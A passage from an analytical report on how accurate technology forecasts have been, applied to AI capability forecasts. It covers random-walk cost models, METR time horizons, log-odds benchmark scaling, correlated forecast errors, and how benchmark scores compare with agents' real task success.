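| Mullins, all subjects | Over 20 years | 36% |

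The two studies reach different results for long horizons, possibly because of how their documents were chosen. Muehlhauser's organization picked documents partly for their analytical rigor, while the earlier project used whatever public documents it could find. The mix of subjects doesn't explain the difference, because 37% of the technology forecasts in Mullins's study succeeded.

Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon of the predicted date. A ten-year forecast could be three years early or late, but a one-year forecast would have less than four months' leeway either way. If Fye and colleagues used the same rule, the equal hit rates in the first two rows mean that the shorter forecasts came much closer to the actual dates, measured in months or years. Mullins's rule is far stricter than the one Todd applied to company leaders.

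None of these figures covers a one-year horizon. The shortest band is one to five years, and Kott and Perconti note that an overwhelming majority of technology forecasts look three to five years ahead. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2020 research agenda, defines near-term forecasts as looking less than two years ahead, so much of that band is medium-term by its definition. The closest evidence comes from Tetlock's experts on politics and economics. They were less accurate at three to five years than at one or two, although Muehlhauser found the difference smaller than he had expected from other people's descriptions.

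The long-range studies include a rare check on forecasters' confidence. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of technologists later graded the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) and judged fewer than half the forecasts good and timely. Muehlhauser (2017) estimates that the pair were roughly 90 to 95% confident and that about 45% of their forecasts came true. Hardly any other forecasters in these studies gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them.

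### Trends against expert opinion

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate overall, but the events experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Amodei's forecast about code fits this pattern when applied to Anthropic, because any error there was mainly in the timing.

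Numerical trends also did better than expert opinion in Mullins's follow-up. After she removed 12 outliers, 49% of the trend forecasts were successful, compared with 17% of the expert forecasts. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general. That report's forecasts were also hard to grade. One was that the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka, which fits that description, had been in service since 1942.

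The numerical forecasts came from three documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 68% right, a United Nations study of urban population 43%, and a United Nations study of agriculture 20%. With so few documents, it is hard to tell whether a higher hit rate reflects a better method or an easier subject.

Mullins compared each method with a random guess, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. The guess could be any year up to 36 years ahead, for an event that could happen at any time in 59 years. That is a very weak baseline, and Muehlhauser says he doesn't find it convincing. She concludes that every method beat it, including expert opinion, which succeeded 17% of the time. But her test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, so passing it doesn't show that a method was better. Numerical trends, models and scenarios clearly beat the guess, but expert opinion did not.

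Both studies found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. In Mullins's study, this applies only to the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. The other 187 had no actual date to compare with and probably include many of the most optimistic forecasts, so the finding is weak evidence that forecasters were unbiased.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they couldn't explain why. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti studied forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and found a large, statistically significant difference in accuracy between technologies for gathering and processing information and those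 with mainly physical effects.

### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a forecasting method that needs no judgment about whether an event happened. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model is a random walk with drift:

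log cost next year = log cost this year + drift + noise

The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. The noise is a random shock of typical size K. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. Someone who fits a straight line to all the past data would instead expect the price to return to that line.

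The forecast is simply the latest cost with the average past drift added for each year ahead. Its expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is:

Squared error / K² = [(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift and the noise. The first τ is there because each year adds another shock. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated drift. That error repeats every year, so its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the horizon, but shrinks with more past data. The fraction at the front allows for uncertainty about K.

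### One year of solar prices

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The central forecast for 2014 is therefore $0.82 × e^(−0.10), or about $0.74.

For one year ahead, the formula gives (32/30) × (1 + 1/33), or about 1.10. Multiplying by K² gives a squared error of 0.0247, so the typical error is about 0.157 on the logarithmic scale, or roughly 16%. The 80% interval runs from about $0.61 to $0.91, which includes the 2013 price. Under the model, the price has about a one in four chance of rising, even though solar panels have one of the best-known downward trends of any technology.

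The trend therefore adds little at this horizon. A forecast of "no change" would have a typical error of about 0.18, only slightly worse than the trend's 0.157. At ten years, the same formula gives "no change" about twice the error of the trend, because drift accumulates faster than noise. For a technology like solar panels, a forecaster who follows the right trend can still be less accurate over one year than someone who predicts no change.

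With only five past changes, the formula gives 2.4 instead of 1.10. Most of the increase comes from the fraction at the front, which doubles the result because five changes are too few to show how noisy a technology is. The main problem with forecasting one year ahead from a short record is therefore not knowing how wide the range should be. For the same estimate of K, the 80% interval must be about a quarter wider than with 33 changes.

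### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. For each technology and each possible starting year, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast its cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the simple model predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. After the researchers allowed for this, the model matched the errors well at most horizons. For solar panels, the correction barely changes the predicted squared error at one year but increases it by about 80% at ten years.

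The corrected model fit worst one and two years ahead, where the actual errors were still visibly larger than it predicted. The one-year result was at the edge of what chance could explain, so one-year ranges from this method may be a little too narrow. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias toward fast or slow progress.

Farmer and Lafond also selected their technologies with hindsight. They dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, so the test makes extrapolating trends look somewhat more accurate than it would be in practice.

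Experts did worse on nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that, for several decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. They also compared their solar forecast with two surveys of experts. In one, the experts' ranges looked narrow next to the model's, though the survey asked about the cost of electricity, not panels. In the other, the experts' probabilities were broadly similar to the model's. Farmer and Lafond recommend using experts and trends together.

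### How far this carries over to AI

AI belongs to the group of technologies that forecasters have predicted best, which is mildly encouraging. But *Forecasting AI Progress* points out that Mullins's 2012 study covered computers and not AI specifically. Forecasts about computers often concern speed, storage or price, which engineers have measured in the same units for decades.

Most AI benchmarks don't last long enough for Farmer and Lafond's formula, which works only with more than three past yearly changes. The best score on FrontierMath, for example, went from 2% to 94% in less than two years. Monthly scores would supply more data points, but many would just repeat the previous record. Percentage scores also stop at 100%, so they can't keep improving the way a cost can keep halving.

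METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, and its record goes back to 2019. But it is hard to measure in what Farmer and Lafond call "invariant units". Their example is the television set, whose quality improved so much that its prices in different decades are hard to compare. METR has changed its tasks, which makes its time horizons similarly hard to compare.

The method also assumes that the drift stays the same. In Farmer and Lafond's data, this held well enough that forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to 16 years. AI may be different, since METR's trend lines are steeper when fitted without the early years. Spending is one possible reason, as it was for the Atari scores that Brundage forecast. If part of AI's recent progress comes from rapidly growing budgets, progress will slow when the budgets stop growing. New Space Economy lists lost funding, physical limits and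 supply shortages among the usual reasons that extrapolation fails.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI is that, across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by more than half in a typical year, and had a K of 0.83. Applied to its 12 yearly changes, the formula gives a 60% interval for the next year that extends by a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. Cotra's 60% interval for METR's time horizon was 15 to 40 hours around a median of 24, a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. If time horizons are as noisy as sequencing costs, her interval should have been about 11 to 51 hours.

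## Which way the errors lean, and why

Forecasts about most technologies have turned out too early about as often as too late. The evidence is mixed on whether AI is an exception, as many people think it is. Looking back over the 18 months to October 2026, Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. But the enthusiasts' medians for 2025 were mostly close, their forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and outcomes in Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament fell evenly on both sides of the forecasts. These results cover different years, people and questions, which explains most of the disagreement.

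### The record by year, group and question

The table lists the main capability forecasts with a horizon of about a year or less.

| Period forecast | Forecasters | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Brundage | All four misses too optimistic |
| To June 2022 | Hypermind's forecasters | Far too low on language benchmarks, too high on altered pictures |
| To June 2023 | Steinhardt and Metaculus | Close on both language benchmarks |
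| 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | Close on two benchmarks, too low on two, too high on one |
| 2025 | Cotra | Slightly too high on most benchmarks |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Mostly ahead of events |
| 2026, as of early December | Cotra, METR staff, Manifold traders, LEAP | Too low on time horizons |

The forecasts for 2022 and 2026 were mostly too low, the ones for 2017 too high, and the ones for 2023 and 2025 close or mixed. Someone who always expects a typical year will guess too low in fast years and too high in slow ones, without any lasting bias. But if progress keeps speeding up, a "typical" year will always be slower than the next one, and the forecasts will tend to be too low. Five periods are too few to tell which explanation is right.

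Whether forecasters seem to have expected too much or too little can also change within months. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting eight hours by then. In a LessWrong thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one commenter noted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75%, when *AI 2027* had forecast 85%. Another couldn't see how any model that year would reach eight times GPT-5's 80% time horizon. A review written that month would probably have concluded that forecasters expected too much. The following February, METR measured a time horizon of more than eight hours, and by October Todd was concluding that forecasters had expected too little.

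The errors also depend on how fast each group expects AI to improve. The public expects the slowest progress, followed by superforecasters and experts, then enthusiasts, then company leaders. Enthusiasts and experts both forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The enthusiasts' median was 40% in the winter of 2024–25, and the median LEAP expert said 31% the following summer. The outcome was about 40%, so the experts did worse despite having half a year more evidence. The enthusiasts were partly lucky, because their median combined low answers from before o3 with high ones from after it. Still, the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI fits the expert panel much better than the enthusiasts.

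The largest underestimates have been about mathematics. Revenue forecasts have also been too low, even from people who overestimated other things. Todd notes that *AI 2027* forecast that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. Forecasts of public concern about AI, and company leaders' forecasts about jobs, have mostly been too high.

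The even spread of errors in the Metaculus tournament is weak evidence against Todd's view, because it came from opposite errors that canceled out. On benchmarks alone, the tournament's forecasts were too low, which supports his view.

*AI 2027* is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its authors' median forecast was slower than their story. Their first review found that events lagged the story most on how much AI speeds up AI research, but that gap may have closed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) put this faster progress several months ahead of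 the *AI 2027* timeline. The comparison is loose because METR studied one company without a controlled experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

Overall, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI capabilities, but most of that bias comes from two periods of fast progress and from people who expected progress to slow.

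### Choosing a trend

Anyone who extends a time horizon trend needs a starting value and a doubling time:

time horizon in a year = time horizon now × 2^(12/d)

In early January 2026, the longest time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. If it doubled every seven months, as it had since 2019, it would grow by a factor of 2^(12/7), or 3.3, in a year and reach about 16 hours. Doubling every four months would multiply it by 2³, or 8, to about 39 hours.

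People had good reasons for either choice. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt estimated the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A doubling time of 135 days would give about 31 hours.

The midpoint between the two trends' values of 16 and 39 hours is about 25 hours on a logarithmic scale, close to Cotra's median of 24. Her 60% range of 15 to 40 hours also roughly matches the span between the trends. Her median would be off by a factor of about 1.5 whichever trend held. In November the best models were at about 40 hours, so the faster trend was nearly exact, as far as METR's old and new tasks can be compared.

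A middle value would have been too high if progress had slowed. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicted such a slowdown. Its author estimated the recent doubling time at 3.5 months and expected it to return to seven by the end of 2026. Starting from METR's revised value of 5 hours 20 minutes, a year at the faster pace gives 57 hours, and a year at the slower pace gives less than 18. The result was about 40 hours, so progress may have slowed somewhat, but not much.

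Fithian found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. The best models' time horizons passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so part of the fast growth in those years was easy. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, yet time horizons kept doubling about as fast, which makes the continued growth more impressive.

The starting value was uncertain too. METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes had a confidence interval from under 2 hours to 21 hours, a much wider range than the gap between the two trends. The doubling time is more reliable, but ErnestScribbler notes that it could be biased if METR timed stronger professionals on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then take an average professional longer than METR's figures suggest, and AI's time horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows.

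### Percentage points and log-odds

Benchmark forecasters face a similar problem because a gain of two percentage points can mean very different amounts of progress. A better scale is the logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the share of tasks that the AI gets right. A score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98, and a score of 4% means odds of 4 to 96, about twice as high.

| Rise in score | Percentage points | Log-odds |
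|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |

On a log-odds scale, the rise from 2% to 4% is much closer to a rise from 10% to 20% than to one from 10% to 12%. This scale suits benchmarks because their tasks vary in difficulty. A steadily improving model first solves a few easy tasks, then many of medium difficulty, and finally the few hardest ones.

Suppose a score rises from 2% to 10% in a year and its log-odds keep rising at the same rate. The next three yearly scores will be 38%, 77% and 95%. Someone who forecasts the first of these by adding last year's gain in percentage points will get 18%, 20 points too low. The same method gives 66% the following year, when the score is 77%, and 116% the year after that, when the score is 95%.

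A forecaster who thinks in percentage points will thus tend to guess too low when scores are low and too high when scores are near the maximum. The 2025 survey fits this pattern. Respondents guessed too low on Cybench and OSWorld, which started at 35% and 24.5%, and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which started highest.

Errors in the benchmark make the last few points even harder to gain. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55% when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 88%. If every problem were solvable, the ratio of solved to unsolved problems would have to rise from 55:45 to 88:12, a factor of 6. If a tenth of the problems had no correct solution, the highest possible score would be 90%, and the ratio among solvable problems would have to rise from 55:35 to 88:2, a factor of 28. Under the same assumption, the actual score of 80.9% would be an improvement by a factor of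 5.7.

LEAP's experts may not have noticed how large a slowdown they were forecasting on FrontierMath. The best score had risen from about 1% to 19% in the ten months to April 2025, and their median forecast for the end of 2027 was 55%. That forecast implies that the pace would fall from 1.8 percentage points a month to 1.1, or to about a sixth of its earlier rate when measured in log-odds.

However, extending the log-odds trend from those ten months would have given 74% at the end of 2025. The actual score was 40%, much closer to the experts' 31%. Most of the earlier rise had come from a single release, o3. Very low scores also depend on a handful of problems, yet going from 1% to 2% adds as much to the log-odds as going from 33% to 50%. Log-odds help with the shape of the curve, but a forecaster still needs several releases to estimate how steep it is.

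### Old figures, sudden jumps and overreaction

Fast growth quickly makes starting figures obsolete. If something doubles every four months, a figure that is two months old is 29% too low. Forecasts that apply exactly the right growth rate to it will still be 29% too low. The enthusiasts' revenue forecast had this problem because the survey's starting figure was 27% too low.

AI also improves in jumps, because companies release models every few months and each can be far ahead of the last. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the time horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 12 hours. At a seven-month doubling time, that increase would take about eight months. The same person's forecasts would have looked too high at the end of January and too low at the end of February.

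People then tend to overreact to the jump. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* compared METR's early estimates for GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (870 minutes), released 56 days apart, and calculated a doubling time of 49 days. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached about 700 hours in nine months. The newsletter's own forecast was lower. It estimated a doubling time of 77 days and shrinking, and predicted more than 60 hours by July. In November the best models were still at about 40 hours.

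A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was roughly on the existing straight line. Part of the jump in the 50% time horizon was therefore probably noise.

### Why a year's forecasts fail together

A long list of wrong forecasts is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks. Epoch AI suggests that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey were correlated because they all reflect one underlying level of capability. If the year's best models are better than expected, nearly every benchmark forecast will be too low.

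A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose someone makes n forecasts with errors of the same typical size σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If the errors were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated forecasts therefore carry as much information about bias as this number of independent ones:

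n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Twelve forecasts with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.8, as much as 1.2. Adding more questions hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasts can never exceed one divided by the correlation. These correlations are illustrative, but a dozen benchmark questions could easily carry little more information than one or two.

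Suppose ten or more of a forecaster's twelve outcomes land above their median forecasts. If the errors were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have a 2% chance of this result, so it would be good evidence of bias. But if the errors follow bell curves with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, every count from 0 to 12 is equally likely, and the chance of ten or more is 3 in 13, or 23%.

Todd's examples from 2026 include FrontierMath, time horizons and unsolved mathematics problems. These all depended on the same few generations of models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to several. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament and the surveys of AI researchers were also too low, but the questions resolved during the same bursts of progress.

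Agreement between measures can mislead in the same way. *METR Time Horizons* compared METR's faster trend with Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, which had also sped up in early 2024. The agreement makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks created the speed-up, but it doesn't make the faster pace more likely to last, because both measures include many of the same models.

Forecasters can allow for this by first estimating how fast the whole field will move. They might give a 30% chance to a fast year, 50% to a typical one and 20% to a slow one, and then forecast each benchmark under all three. The range for each benchmark may barely change, but the forecaster will know that the forecasts could all be too high or all too low, and would count ten such misses as one wrong judgment about the year.

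### Benchmarks and practical work

Someone could forecast every benchmark score correctly and still misjudge what AI can do in practice. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models get more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". It also notes that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, which can involve millions of lines of code.

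A solution can also pass a test without being good enough to use. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that passed SWE-bench's tests, because of poor quality or broken conventions. If the same share applied to the best system of 2025, which scored 80.9%, its solutions would be usable on about 40% of the tasks. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, a method that works less well where success is hard to define.

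*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the 80% time horizons implied by benchmark scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. For matching models, the benchmark figure was 33 times the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes.

The best reply uses the same kind of data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed, without human intervention, tasks that the company's researchers had given them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the results.

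| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A straight line through each month's two results, with log-odds on one axis and the logarithm of human time on the other, gives a rough 50% time horizon. It rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. That is close to the pace of METR's chart, though still far below the 40-hour horizon of the best models in November.

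The same lines put the 80% time horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, so it hardly moved. Naam likewise found that OpenAI's 80% time horizon was growing much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. Both sides can therefore be right about the same data if they require different levels of reliability from the agent.

Growth at 80% success can be slow even if agents are improving quickly. If nearly one request in five is unclear or impossible, agents will barely reach 80% even on short tasks, however capable they become. Naam responds to a criticism about impossible tasks, but a user whose unclear request fails still has to do the work.

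These estimates are rough because each line is based on two points and the 80% figures lie far outside the measured range. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit agents, and understate it if they began delegating more ambitious tasks. Users do seem to be getting more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI* found that the share of individual users giving OpenAI's Codex at least one task that would take a human more than eight hours, whether or not Codex finished it, rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

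The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* mentions agents that built a C compiler and ported a large game, precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thought agents already had a time horizon of more than 100 hours on software tasks specified this precisely. METR's tasks are less precisely specified than those projects but tidier than most office work, so the time horizons measured on them fall in between.

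The objection is therefore right about the level of practical ability. A forecast of 40 hours on METR's chart can come true while agents still fail at half of the two-hour tasks researchers give them. The objection is weaker about the pace of progress, because completion of real tasks has also risen quickly, at least when a 50% success rate is good enough.

Forecasters could predict the completion rates directly. If the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's delegated tasks keeps doubling every five months, it will reach about 12 hours by October 2027. The company hasn't said when it will next publish the figures, so a forecasting question would need a rule for how to resolve if they aren't out in time.
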